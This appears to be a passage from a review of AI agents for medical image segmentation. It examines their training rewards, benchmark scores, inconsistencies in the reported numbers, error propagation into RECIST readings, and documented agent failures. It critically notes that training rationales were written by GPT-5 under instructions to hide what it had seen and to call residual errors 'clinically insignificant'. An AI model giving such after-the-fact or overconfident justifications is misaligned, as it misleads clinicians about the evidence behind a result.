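| Reinforcement learning only | 0.678 | 2.23 |
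| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 0.794 | 2.11 |

Supervised training raised Dice by 0.506, and reinforcement learning added another 0.025. Most of the agent's ability therefore came from copying the simulator. The table gives one result for each version and no range across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

Reinforcement learning alone worked well where the target is easy to find. It scored 0.834 on X-rays, about the same as the full system's 0.833, but only 0.401 on CT, where the full system scored 0.720. An untrained model has to find an organ by trial and error before it can earn much reward, and abdominal organs on CT are hard to find that way.

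IBISAgent reports the opposite result. On its private tumour images, reinforcement learning alone gave an IoU of 0.628, compared with 0.534 for supervised training alone. One possible reason is that IBISAgent used 888,000 question-and-answer pairs for reinforcement learning, including ordinary medical questions, while MedSAM-Agent used about 9,000 selected examples. The two papers also used different test images, so their results do not settle which stage matters more.

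Even a trained agent sometimes makes a mask worse. *MedSAM-Agent* charts the share of images whose IoU rose, fell or stayed the same at each turn, for a set of chest X-rays and a set of ultrasound scans taken during childbirth. It describes the improvements as the vast majority but gives no percentage for masks that got worse. That percentage matters for safety because the average can rise even while masks for a group of patients get worse.

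The trained agent can switch tools with little loss of accuracy. After training with MedSAM2, it had a Dice score of 0.773 on the BTCV scans with that tool, 0.763 with SAM 2 and 0.761 with IMISNet, another interactive medical tool. On polyps, the three scores were 0.809, 0.808 and 0.798. IBISAgent's IoU on its private images varied by less than 0.003 across four tools. These results suggest that the agent's choice of where to point matters more than which of these tools draws the outline. However, all of the tools accept similar prompts, so the tests don't show that an agent could adapt to a very different interface.

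### Comparison with a single correct prompt

*MedSAM-Agent* claims that its agent surpasses the theoretical upper bound of single prompts across all evaluated modalities, meaning types of scan. The single prompts are a box drawn around the reference mask and a click at its centre. The paper's own Dice scores support a narrower claim:

| System | CT | MRI | X-ray | Ultrasound | Retina | Endoscopy | Mean |
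|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMISNet, one reference box | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.841 | 0.905 | 0.779 |
| Agent with IMISNet | 0.732 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.658 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.763 |
| MedSAM2, one reference click | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.843 | 0.591 | 0.414 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| MedSAM2, one reference box | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.897 | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.925 | 0.876 |
| Agent with MedSAM2 | 0.720 | 0.793 | 0.833 | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.794 |

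(The paper labels the MedSAM2 rows "MedSAM" but cites MedSAM2 for them.)

With IMISNet, the agent does better than the reference box on X-ray and ultrasound, but worse on the other four image types and on average. With MedSAM2, it does worse than the reference box on all six types, and worse than even a single reference click on CT, X-ray and endoscopy.

The evidence for this claim is a chart of results on the chest X-rays and childbirth ultrasound scans, with IMISNet as the tool. IMISNet segments these images poorly from boxes, which leaves more errors for later clicks to correct. On the ultrasound scans, the agent using IMISNet reached a Dice of 0.756, compared with 0.625 for IMISNet given a reference box. With MedSAM2 as the tool, the agent scored 0.798, lower than the 0.896 for MedSAM2 given a reference box.

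The agent has a harder task than the systems that outperform it because it has to find the target itself. Comparing them still helps separate errors in finding the target from errors in outlining it. On CT scans of lung nodules, MedSAM2 reached a Dice of 0.763 when given one click at the centre of the reference mask, while the agent reached 0.523 with the same tool. MedSAM2 could usually outline a nodule once it had the right location, so much of the agent's error probably came from pointing to the wrong place. On X-rays of normal lungs, which are large and easy to find, the agent scored 0.973, and prompting with the reference box gave 0.976.

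The agent was weakest on breast lesions in contrast mammograms, with a Dice of 0.375, compared with 0.692 for the reference box. For targets like these, a radiologist who drew one accurate box would probably get a better mask than the agent gets from its refinement loop. However, the experiment did not test the looser box that a hurried radiologist would draw.

The agent's advantage over one-pass language models is also modest. Its mean Dice on the same six types of scan was 0.794, compared with 0.776 for UniBiomed, which produces masks with a special token as LISA does. UniBiomed was slightly better on CT and MRI.

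### Click rewards and backtracking in IBISAgent

*IBISAgent* trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a short explanation and then place a click, for up to 20 actions. MedSAM2 receives each new click together with the earlier clicks and the previous mask. The reward for a segmentation run is the average of five terms:

- *Format* gives 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order.
- *Answer* gives 3 points for a final IoU above 0.80, 2 above 0.70, 1 above 0.50 and otherwise none.
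- *Click* gives 1 for a positive click on missed tissue or a negative click on extra tissue, and takes away 1 for any other click.
- *Progress* gives 1 when an action raises IoU, by any amount.
- *Length* gives 1 if the run stays within a set number of steps and takes away 0.2 for each step beyond it.

This scheme is less sensitive to a final mistake than MedSAM-Agent's. If IoU falls from 0.70 to 0.66 on the last click, the answer still earns 1 point because both values lie in the same band. The click earns no progress reward, but the scheme adds no separate penalty for ending below the best mask. A final IoU of 0.81 also earns as much as one of 0.95.

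The click reward gives the model more specific feedback than the final score does. A model could otherwise learn that a run went well without learning which clicks were in sensible places. On the private tumour images, combinations of the last three rewards had these effects:

| Rewards added to format and answer | IoU | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.690 | 13.44 |
| Length | 0.690 | 7.22 |
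| Click and progress | 0.721 | 9.68 |
| Click, progress and length | 0.721 | 4.89 |

The click and progress rewards improved the masks, and the length reward roughly halved the number of steps without changing accuracy. Many of the steps in the longer runs therefore did not improve the final mask, so a result isn't more reliable just because the agent inspected it more times.

Even with fewer steps, the agent is slow. On a public test set, it averaged 3.67 steps and 28.7 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor. Four other medical systems took between 3.1 and 10.4 seconds on the same hardware. At 28.7 seconds a slice, the agent would take about 48 minutes to segment an organ that spans 100 CT slices if it processed them one after another.

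IBISAgent's supervised training data also includes mistakes, whereas MedSAM-Agent filters them out of its own. Some of IBISAgent's sequences contain a wrong click, followed by a return to the previous state and a better click. Others start with a mask of the wrong structure, which the agent has to discard before segmenting the one the user requested. The penalty calculation leaves out the wrong clicks, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

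Adding these examples raised IoU on the private images from 0.689 to 0.721 in the version that also used reinforcement learning. The examples made the training set both larger and more varied, so backtracking may not account for the whole gain. The paper illustrates successful recoveries with a few cases but does not report how often the agent backtracks or how often it is right to do so. The published prompt allows a positive click, a negative click or termination but has no command to undo a click, so it is unclear how the agent goes back.

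The agent's written explanations should also be read with caution. GPT-5 wrote the explanations used for training after seeing the correct next click and a version of the image with the errors marked in colour, but it was told to write as if it had seen only the scan and the green mask. Human annotators then checked the explanations for format and correctness. The agent learns from them to give an anatomical reason for each click, although the simulator chose the clicks in the training examples by measuring error regions.

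The instructions for the final step required GPT-5 to conclude that the mask was highly accurate and that any remaining imperfections were "clinically insignificant". The simulator had ended the sequence because of an overlap score, without assessing how the remaining error would affect a patient. A clinician who reads similar wording from the trained agent could mistake it for a clinical judgement.

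### Doubts about IBISAgent's highest scores

*IBISAgent* also claims to beat reference boxes on all three of its test sets. On the private images, it had an IoU of 0.721 without a box, against 0.592 for MedSAM2 with one. MedSAM-Agent used the same tool but scored lower than the reference box on every type of scan. Different test images could explain part of the disagreement, but some of IBISAgent's scores are also inconsistent with one another.

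IBISAgent reports two average Dice scores that are too high for the average IoUs it reports with them. The formula that converts an image's IoU to Dice flattens as IoU rises, so the average Dice over a test set cannot exceed the Dice that corresponds to the average IoU. When the agent starts from a reference box on the private images, the paper reports an IoU of 0.7296, which limits the average Dice to 0.8437, but it gives the Dice as 0.8483. On the public test set, it reports an IoU of 0.8156, which limits the Dice to 0.8984, but it gives 0.9011.

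Rounding is too small to explain either difference. The researchers may have averaged the two scores in different ways, or the table may contain an error. The agent's main result on the private images, an IoU of 0.7209 and a Dice of 0.8378, lies exactly at the limit. Scores averaged over separate images would come this close to the limit only if the agent had almost the same IoU on every image, across seven types of cancer. Pooling the pixels of all the images before calculating the scores would also put them at the limit, but the scores for MedSAM2 with a reference box, 0.5924 and 0.6449, are inconsistent with pooling. Until the researchers explain how they calculated these figures, the claim to outperform a correct box is weak evidence for the refinement loop.

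## How these systems are tested and what the scores leave out

Even a correctly calculated average can be a poor guide to whether a system is safe. An overlap score doesn't show where the errors are, and averaging scores over a test set hides which patients they affect.

### What an overlap score leaves out

Dice counts wrong pixels without regard to their position. A round tumour with a radius of 50 pixels covers about 7,854 pixels. A mask that extends one pixel too far all the way round includes 317 extra pixels, and its Dice is 2 × 7,854 ÷ (7,854 + 8,171) = 0.98. If the same 317 pixels form a lump on one side, about 18 pixels across, Dice is still 0.98. In radiotherapy, the thin rim would slightly widen the treated area, while the lump could put part of the spinal cord in the beam.

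Measuring the distance between outlines would distinguish the two masks. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. It is 1 pixel for the rim and about 18 for the lump. The main results in *MedSAM-Agent* and *IBISAgent* include Dice and IoU but no measure of distance between outlines.

The same boundary error also lowers the Dice score more on a small target. A segmentation that extends one pixel too far all the way around a lesion with a radius of 3 pixels scores only 0.72. A low average on small lesions can therefore come from slight boundary errors, complete misses or both.

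When a patient has several lesions, a large one can dominate the Dice score. Suppose a liver contains one tumour of 10,000 voxels and another of 100. A mask that covers the first perfectly and misses the second scores 2 × 10,000 ÷ (10,100 + 10,000) = 0.995. The missed tumour could change the patient's treatment, but it lowers the score by only 0.005. Counting the lesions a system finds and misses would reveal the error.

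A test set with the target in every image cannot measure how often a system outlines a lesion that isn't there. The private test set in *IBISAgent* contains only cancer cases. The segmentation questions generated for training also name only objects that are present in the image. Some ask whether a structure is present and request a mask if it is, but the correct answer is always yes.

If 50 of 1,000 people screened have a tumour and a system wrongly outlines a tumour in 10% of the other 950, it produces 95 false masks. These masks don't affect a mean Dice score calculated only from the 50 people with tumours.

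### Equal averages, different risks

Two imaginary systems outline tumours in the same ten patients:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dice for patients 1 to 9 | 0.81 each | 0.90 each |
| Dice for patient 10 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mean Dice | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.27 |

System B draws better outlines for nine patients, but for patient 10 it marks only healthy tissue or nothing. Without review, that patient's treatment could miss the tumour. If a doctor checks every mask and reliably notices such failures, System B may be more useful, because its other masks need less correction. Unlike the mean, the share of masks below a minimum Dice would help a hospital choose between the two systems.

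Rare failures are also easy to miss in a small test. If a system fails badly on 1% of patients, a test on 100 patients has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no failures. A test needs 299 patients to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The liver ultrasound dataset in *MedSAM-Agent* has only 39 images, and IBISAgent's private set has 100 images for each of six cancers and 400 for breast cancer.

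The overall score also depends on how the datasets are averaged. *MedSAM-Agent* averages the datasets within each type of scan, then averages the six types, so its single retinal dataset counts as much towards the overall mean as its six CT datasets combined. Its X-ray score of 0.833 is the average of five chest X-ray datasets, which score between 0.874 and 0.973, and one breast-lesion dataset, which scores 0.375.

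The ranking of the systems depends on this weighting. The agent's published mean is 0.018 higher than that of UniBiomed, the one-pass model. If each dataset counted in proportion to its number of images and masks, UniBiomed would lead by about 0.01, largely because it does better on kidney scans and on AMOS-CT, the biggest dataset. This estimate is approximate because the published dataset sizes do not separate training and test images. A hospital would need to weight the results to match its own patients.

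### Why scores from different papers do not compare

UniBiomed looks like a strong system in one paper and a weak one in another. These are the mean Dice scores for three published medical models, with IBISAgent's percentages converted to the 0-to-1 scale:

| Model | *MedSAM-Agent*, six scan types | *IBISAgent*, public test set | *IBISAgent*, MeCOVQA-G+ | *IBISAgent*, private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
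| UniBiomed | 0.776 | 0.583 | 0.317 | 0.416 |
| Citrus-V | 0.482 | 0.376 | 0.527 | 0.386 |
| MedPLIB | 0.144 | 0.274 | 0.412 | 0.278 |

UniBiomed comes first on three of the four tests and last on MeCOVQA-G+, possibly because MedPLIB and Citrus-V learned from images and questions similar to those in that benchmark. MedPLIB introduced the original version with 100,000 training examples, and Citrus-V later expanded it. MedSAM-Agent prepares its data in the same format as UniBiomed, which may help UniBiomed on that data.

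Overlap between training and test data can raise a score in two ways. A model may have been trained on the test images themselves, which makes its score too high. Or it may have been trained on other images from the same scanners and annotators, which helps it on the test but may not help at a new hospital. *IBISAgent* acknowledges that competing models' training data partly overlap with its own and uses the private images to avoid leakage, but other researchers cannot check a result on images they do not have.

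Scores also depend on whether researchers retrain the rival systems. IBISAgent's developers retrained two general-purpose models on their own data, and Dice scores on their public test set rose from 0.141 to 0.257 for LISA and from 0.221 to 0.355 for VisionReasoner. They tested UniBiomed, Citrus-V and MedPLIB as released, so some of IBISAgent's lead over those three may come from its training data.

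In a better-matched comparison in the same paper, several medical language models placed prompts for MedSAM2 after training on IBISAgent's data. The best of them, Lingshu, scored 0.376 on the private images, compared with 0.838 for IBISAgent. This suggests the training data alone do not explain IBISAgent's lead, although the inconsistencies in its reported averages weaken the evidence.

### MedFlowBench: checking the evidence behind an answer

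A refinement agent has to find the right part of a scan and operate software before it can correct anything. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) tests language models on this kind of work using whole examinations instead of selected images. The models give a diagnosis or another clinical assessment, not a mask. The benchmark does not test MedSAM-Agent or IBISAgent, but its tasks require some of the same skills, such as pointing to a lesion and judging what a segmentation tool returns.

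The benchmark, MedFlowBench, puts a model in control of 3D Slicer, a program for viewing scans, or QuPath, a program for viewing microscope slides. An interface called MedOpenClaw carries out the model's commands and logs them. It allows only listed operations, such as scrolling, zooming and recording a location. The model has at most 20 rounds of commands on scans.

The model must then submit both an answer and evidence for it. A program checks the evidence against annotations that the model cannot see:

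| Task | Cases | Answer | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 495 | Type of tumour | Slice positions on three axes, each within the tumour's extent |
| Repeat brain MRI | 139 | Response to treatment | Correct yes-or-no statements about the lesions in the later scan |
| Lung PET/CT | 162 | Tumour location, two parts of the cancer stage, tissue type and grade | Three correct slice positions and a point inside the tumour |
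| Breast tissue slides | 113 | One of seven diagnoses | A point inside a region annotated with that diagnosis |
| Lymph-node slides | 550 | Whether cancer is present and the size category of the largest deposit | A point inside the cancer |

The lymph-node task includes slides without cancer, which test whether a model can correctly submit no location.

Each case has an answer score and a Strict score:

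Strict = answer score × *E*

*E* is 1 if the evidence passes and 0 if it fails. If a model gets four of the five lung answers right, its answer score is 0.8. Its Strict score is also 0.8 if the slice positions are correct and the point lies in the tumour. Otherwise, the Strict score is 0.

Two of the strongest models had these average scores without specialised analysis tools:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Strict | GPT-5.5, answer | GPT-5.5, Strict |
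|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Repeat brain MRI | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Lung PET/CT | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.34 | 0.15 | No score | No score |
| Lymph-node slides | 0.26 | 0.12 | No score | No score |

On brain MRI, nearly all of Gemini's correct diagnoses came with valid slice positions. On lung PET/CT, GPT-5.5 had the highest answer score of any model without analysis tools, but almost none of its answers had valid evidence. It placed its point inside the tumour in only 7% of cases.

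A model can earn a moderate answer score without finding the tumour. GPT-5.4 mini's answer score on the lung task was 0.31, but its rate of correct point placement was 0.00. It could have got some of those answers right by guessing common tissue types and stages. The gap between the answer score and the Strict score therefore helps in judging how far to trust a correct answer.

The Strict scores for different tasks are not directly comparable. Brain tumours are often large, and the brain task accepts any slice that passes through the tumour on each axis. The lung task also requires a point inside the lesion, which may be small, and a point just outside it scores zero. These rules account for some of the difference between 0.73 and 0.03.

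Difficulty with the software accounts for some failures too. In a separate test, models received a single image containing a grid of slices instead of operating a viewer. GPT-5.5's Strict score rose from 0.03 to 0.13 on lung PET/CT and from 0.66 to 0.79 on brain MRI. But on repeat brain MRI, where the model must compare two examinations, GPT-5.5's answer score fell from 0.33 to 0.01. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with the grid on both lung and brain scans.

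The benchmark covers models available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better. It also relies on labels from public datasets, which its developers describe as proxies for a full clinical judgement.

### What analysis tools add

Giving a model a segmentation tool does not reliably improve its results. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* compares three models on lung PET/CT without analysis tools, with a segmentation tool that the model has to guide, and with VISTA3D, which can segment a lung tumour from a single command:

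| Model | Score | No analysis tools | Guided segmentation | VISTA3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Answer | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| | Strict | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Point in tumour | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Answer | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| | Strict | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| | Point in tumour | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Answer | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
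| | Strict | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Point in tumour | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

VISTA3D helped all three models find the tumour, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved its Strict score. Qwen's near-zero Strict score is odd because a point inside the tumour already contains three valid slice positions, one for each axis, which Qwen could have copied into its answer. The score suggests that Qwen usually reported slices that did not match its own point.

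On brain MRI, guided segmentation raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answer score from 0.73 to 0.79 but lowered its Strict score from 0.73 to 0.66. Scoring only the diagnosis would have made the tool look like an improvement.

The benchmark also varied how many operations a model could use. On brain MRI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's Strict score was 0.35 with a limit of one operation, 0.14 with five, 0.60 with ten and 0.71 with fifteen. On lung PET/CT, its score rose from 0.00 to 0.11 at ten operations and then levelled off. Qwen's score on brain MRI stayed between 0.11 and 0.16 with limits from one to twenty. More opportunities to inspect a scan helped the stronger model on a conspicuous target but made little difference to the weaker one.

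### Running the same case again

An average over many patients can stay steady even when the result for each patient changes from run to run. A system that always succeeds on the same 70% of patients has the same success rate as one that has a 70% chance of success on every patient. But running the second system again on the same patient would often give a different result.

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* tested an agent on the same registration case ten times. Registration aligns two scans so that the same part of the body appears in the same place in both. The agent had to calculate the alignment, apply it to the later scan and display that scan over the earlier one to check the match. It completed this sequence in only three runs. In some of the others it aligned the scans but never checked the match, and in some it displayed the later scan without aligning it.

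Ten runs of one segmentation case gave very different results. Some masks covered large areas of healthy brain, while others looked like plausible tumour outlines. In some runs the agent only marked a starting point, and two runs produced no mask.

These repetitions are too few to estimate a general failure rate. Even for the one registration case, three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. But the repetitions do show that a single successful run is weak evidence that an agent can repeat a procedure. The main results for MedSAM-Agent and IBISAgent give one score per test set and don't show how much a mask changes when the agent segments the same image again.

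### Tests on new patients

The refinement agents described so far have been tested by their developers on stored images. A prospective study would fix the method in advance and run the agent on new patients as they arrive, including those with poor scans or no lesion. Ye and colleagues reviewed more than 200 publications available through July 2026 and found that researchers mostly evaluate imaging agents' reasoning and planning indirectly or retrospectively. They also describe prospective validation, workload measurement and recovery from failure as still incompletely studied for agents that coordinate clinical workflows.

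Some of the stored images, including IBISAgent's private set and one of MedSAM-Agent's polyp datasets, come from several hospitals. But *IBISAgent* reports one combined score for its three centres, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent did much worse at one of them. Clinicians also did not use the masks to treat patients, so the test does not measure how often a bad mask would have been used in a patient's care or how long doctors would have spent correcting the bad masks they caught.

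## How a wrong mask becomes a wrong finding

An error in a mask can pass into any measurement, radiotherapy plan or diagnosis that relies on the mask, because those later steps take the mask as given. This is called error propagation.

### From request to report

Suppose a radiologist asks an agent whether a liver tumour has grown since the last scan. The agent's work has five steps:

1. It chooses the scans to compare and a tool to segment them.
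2. It places a prompt, such as a click on the tumour.
3. The tool returns a mask.
4. Software measures the longest diameter of the mask.
5. The agent compares that diameter with the earlier one and writes its conclusion in a report.

Each step loses information. The mask leaves out how faint the tumour's edge was on the scan, the diameter leaves out the shape of the mask, and the report may leave out the diameter. A doctor who reads only the word "progression" cannot tell that the measurement included a strip of healthy liver.

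In a refinement loop, errors can also spread from one round to the next, because each mask helps determine the next correction. If the first click lands on a cyst beside the tumour, later clicks may only refine the outline of the cyst.

In radiotherapy, dose planning can hide a contouring error. Buchner and colleagues describe how planning software optimises the dose for the target that the contour marks. The software also uses that contour to calculate how well the plan covers the target. If the contour leaves out one edge of the tumour, the software can report full coverage even though that edge will receive too little radiation.

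### A tumour that appears to grow

Cancer trials commonly judge treatment by RECIST 1.1, a set of rules published in 2009. For tumours outside the lymph nodes, a reader measures the longest diameter of up to five chosen lesions and adds the diameters. The disease has progressed if the sum is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest sum recorded so far. A new lesion also counts as progression. A fall in the sum of at least 30% from the first scan is a partial response, and changes between these limits count as stable disease.

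Take a patient with one measured tumour that grows from 30 to 33 mm. The result depends on the masks:

| Masks | First scan | Second scan | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 30 mm | 33 mm | +3 mm, 10% | Stable |
| Second spills over the edge by 4 mm | 30 mm | 37 mm | +7 mm, 23% | Progression |
| Both spill over by 4 mm | 34 mm | 37 mm | +3 mm, 9% | Stable |
| First is 4 mm too small | 26 mm | 33 mm | +7 mm, 27% | Progression |

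In the second row, the patient could lose a treatment that is controlling the tumour. Conversely, if the tumour had grown to 37 mm but the mask covered only 33 mm of it, the patient could stay on a treatment that had stopped working.

An overlap score barely reflects this. Suppose the tumour is round and the second mask is perfect except for a spur 4 mm long and 2 mm wide. The spur adds about 8 mm² to an area of 855 mm², so Dice is 0.995, but the longest diameter increases from 33 mm to 37 mm.

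The third row shows that a consistent error can do less harm than an inconsistent one. A tool that always draws tumours slightly too large may still track their growth well. But if an agent draws a different mask each time it segments the same scan, as happened in the repeated runs with MedOpenClaw, it can make an unchanged tumour appear to grow or shrink.

A mask that is too small can affect a patient's results for months. RECIST compares each new scan with the smallest sum of tumour diameters so far, so a mistaken reading of 26 mm remains the reference until someone corrects it or a later sum is smaller.

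Patients with several measured lesions have some protection from this kind of error. If the other lesions added up to 70 mm on both scans, then with the same 4 mm spill the total would rise from 100 to 107 mm. That is only 7%, so the result would remain stable.

### Five steps at 95%

If each of the five steps works for 95% of patients, the whole chain may work for only about 77% (0.95⁵). This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. It also assumes that any single failure spoils the result and that no later step repairs it.

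If the steps don't fail independently, the success rate could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if every step fails on the same 5% of patients, and 75% if each of the five steps fails on a different 5%. Some failures probably fall on the same patients, because a blurred scan could easily cause both a misplaced click and a poor mask.

Developers can avoid assuming that errors are independent by testing each step only on cases that all the earlier steps got right. The product of those success rates is the success rate of the whole chain. Published tests of a segmentation tool often measure something else, such as its accuracy with prompts drawn from the reference mask. A tool that succeeds 95% of the time with those prompts may do much worse with an agent's clicks.

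A final check can raise the success rate, but it can also reject correct results. A chain with a 77.4% success rate gets 774 of 1,000 patients right and 226 wrong. A check that repairs half of the wrong results adds 113 correct ones. If it also rejects 10% of the correct results, it loses 77 of them, for a net gain of 36. At the same repair rate, a check that rejects more than about 15% of the correct results lowers the success rate.

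### What bad tool output does to an answer

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, tested directly how far a bad tool result affects an agent's answer. Their agent, Meissa, is a small multimodal language model that answers questions about medical images. It can ask tools to enlarge part of an image or to mark a structure, and it receives the altered image before it answers. Chen and colleagues took the questions on which Meissa used tools and interfered with what came back. Averaged over three sets of questions, accuracy changed as follows:

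| Interference | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reworded the tools' text output | −0.8 |
| Switched the tools off | −2.8 |
| Replaced the returned images with blank ones | −6.8 |
| Replaced the returned images with random ones | −13.9 |

When its tools returned random images, Meissa lost about five times as much accuracy as when it had no tools. An agent has to rely on its tools to benefit from them, but that reliance also lets their errors affect its answer. The experiment does not measure how much a typical segmentation error lowers accuracy, because a random image is a cruder fault than a plausible but wrong mask.

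Tools can lower accuracy even when nobody interferes with them. On a set of chest X-ray questions, Meissa scored 54.2% when it always answered directly, 45.9% when it had to use tools every time, and 62.8% when it could choose whether to use them. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm from forced tool use to overlong inputs and misleading tool output.

*MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in models not specially trained to use tools. Its environment offers tools for enlarging, segmenting and classifying medical images and looking up medical facts. Access to the tools lowered the average accuracy of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 54.7% to 38.9% on six sets of medical questions. GPT-5 fell from 67.2% to 64.1% when it called tools directly, but rose to 71.6% when it worked within the structured environment.

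### Recorded failures

An agent can treat a mask as evidence of something that isn't in the image. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Meissa was asked whether a microscope image contained gastrointestinal tissue. The image showed only fungal threads and spores. Meissa used the text-prompted tool BiomedParse to mark "gastrointestinal tissue", and the tool returned a mask of 121,312 pixels. Meissa answered yes, reasoning that such a large area confirmed the tissue was present.

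Chen and colleagues classify this as a false positive that overrode a correct visual judgement, but their account doesn't include any judgement by Meissa before it called the tool. The account supports the narrower conclusion that Meissa accepted a false mask as proof.

No minimum area would have separated the false detections from the correct one. In another image, BiomedParse marked 5,192 pixels as free air that was not there, and Meissa again answered yes. In a third, BiomedParse marked 21,682 pixels as pinworm, and the worm was present. This correct detection was larger than the second false one but smaller than the first.

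In these cases, Meissa used a tool that shows where something is to decide whether it was there. It made the same mistake with a tool that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. On a chest X-ray with a large mass, Meissa used this tool to look for a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the lungs and heart. The tool returned a location, as it does for any phrase. A second tool had found no tension pneumothorax, and a third had reported fluid and partial lung collapse, but Meissa still chose tension pneumothorax. The patient had a teratoma, a type of tumour, which needed surgery.

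An agent can also mistake its own error for independent evidence. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* describes a lung PET/CT case in which the agent used VISTA3D to find the tumour. The centre of the mask was less than 2 mm from the centre of the reference tumour. The agent then discarded this mask, moved to a different part of the scan and picked a point about 21 cm from the tumour.

The agent gave that point to VISTA3D as a prompt, and the tool returned a new mask centred about 3 mm from the point. In its final answer, the agent gave the mask's position as the tumour's location. But the match between the point and the mask was weak evidence that the tumour was there, because a tool prompted with a point tends to segment whatever is at that point. The agent got the tumour's grade right and the other four parts of the answer wrong, including the location and both parts of the cancer stage.

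In a brain MRI case, the error arose during measurement. The agent had to compare two scans taken 15 weeks apart. It drew a rough box on a slice from each scan, using the same screen coordinates both times, and converted the boxes into positions in the patient's head. It then reported these measurements:

| Scan | Reported diameters | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 13.5 × 12.3 mm | 166 mm² |
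| Later | 18.3 × 19.9 mm | 364 mm² |

The agent calculated a 119% increase from these figures and reported progressive disease. The correct answer was a partial response, meaning the tumour had shrunk substantially. The diameters were guesses, but reporting them to a tenth of a millimetre made them look like measurements. The agent had not outlined the tumour on either scan, aligned the scans or used a measuring tool. The two boxes were also the same size on screen, so they provided no evidence of growth.

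The written report can be wrong about the evidence even when the earlier software steps produce usable results. In another brain case, the agent aligned two types of MRI image, CT1 and FLAIR, with the corresponding images from an earlier scan. It then instructed the software to apply the CT1 alignment to the CT1 image, but the software applied the FLAIR alignment. The viewer then showed FLAIR images, but the agent cited "registered CT1 volumes" in its explanation and reported stable disease for a patient whose tumour had disappeared.

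Meissa also reached a wrong conclusion despite correct tool output. Six calls to four tools found no sign of abnormality on one patient's chest X-ray. Meissa then described a thickened, irregular airway that none of the tools had reported and chose the wrong answer. A better segmentation tool would not have prevented this error.

The researchers selected all of these cases to illustrate particular failures, so they do not indicate how often each kind occurs.

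### Which tool errors are most common

Lu and colleagues examined failed cases from GPT-5 and InternVL3-8B and sorted the tool-related errors into six types. The percentages below are shares of the failed cases they inspected, not of all the questions the models answered:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Wrong name for a tool setting | 0% | 16.1% |
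| Value in an invalid format | 19.2% | 21.0% |
| Valid value with the wrong content, such as the wrong region | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Malformed or misread tool output | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Wrong reasoning after the tool call | 11.6% | 73.8% |

One case can have several types of error. The figures for InternVL3-8B add up to about 195%, so its failures involved nearly two types each on average. Those for GPT-5 add up to 87.6%, so at least 12.4% of its failures involved none of the six types. The sample is 100 failed cases per benchmark in the paper's main text, but only 100 cases in the table's caption. Percentages such as 2.8% could not come from a single set of 100 cases.

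Software can detect most errors of the first three types because the call fails or breaks a formatting rule. A well-formed request to segment the wrong region is harder to detect, because the tool runs normally and returns a mask, and nothing in the log marks the result as wrong. The two most common error types for InternVL3-8B, wrong content and wrong reasoning, were both hard to detect for this reason.

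Lu and colleagues then tested MedVista-R1, an agent they had trained in the environment, on the same cases and found far fewer tool-related errors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training, because they had chosen the cases on which the untrained models failed. Another model would probably have got some of them right even without better tool use.

Training raised the share of tool calls with the correct format and the right tool from 24.2% to 98.96%. That measure does not show whether the agent used the tool in the right place or interpreted the result correctly.

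### When agents reject bad tool output

Some trained agents detect when a tool has failed. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a brown stain lined the small tubes in a tissue sample. A detection tool marked scattered brown cells. The agent, MedVista-R1, determined that this did not answer the question, enlarged the area around the tubes, found continuous staining and answered correctly. In another example, two tools failed to find tiny structures inside cells, and the agent disregarded their results and answered correctly from the image itself.

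When one tool described a ventilator and a pulse oximeter that were not on a chest X-ray, Meissa similarly identified the description as false because two other tools had found the X-ray clear. In Chen and colleagues' chest X-ray test, Meissa reached the correct answer in 10 of the 14 cases (71%) that they considered recoverable after a tool error. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

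Some of these failures were easy to recognise. In the example Chen and colleagues describe in detail, one tool kept repeating "the patient" and another crashed with an error message. Meissa instead used its own reading of the X-ray and correctly located a broken rib. A neat outline around the wrong structure has no such obvious sign of error, and neither paper reports how often its agent rejects such outlines.

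MedVista-R1's training reward does not directly teach it to make that distinction. A run earns credit for following the required format, for a correct final answer, and for using a tool in a run that ends in a correct answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the tool's output was right, so a run that reaches the correct answer by luck from a false mask can still earn the full reward. *IBISAgent* trains its model more specifically by including wrong clicks and recoveries in the training data.

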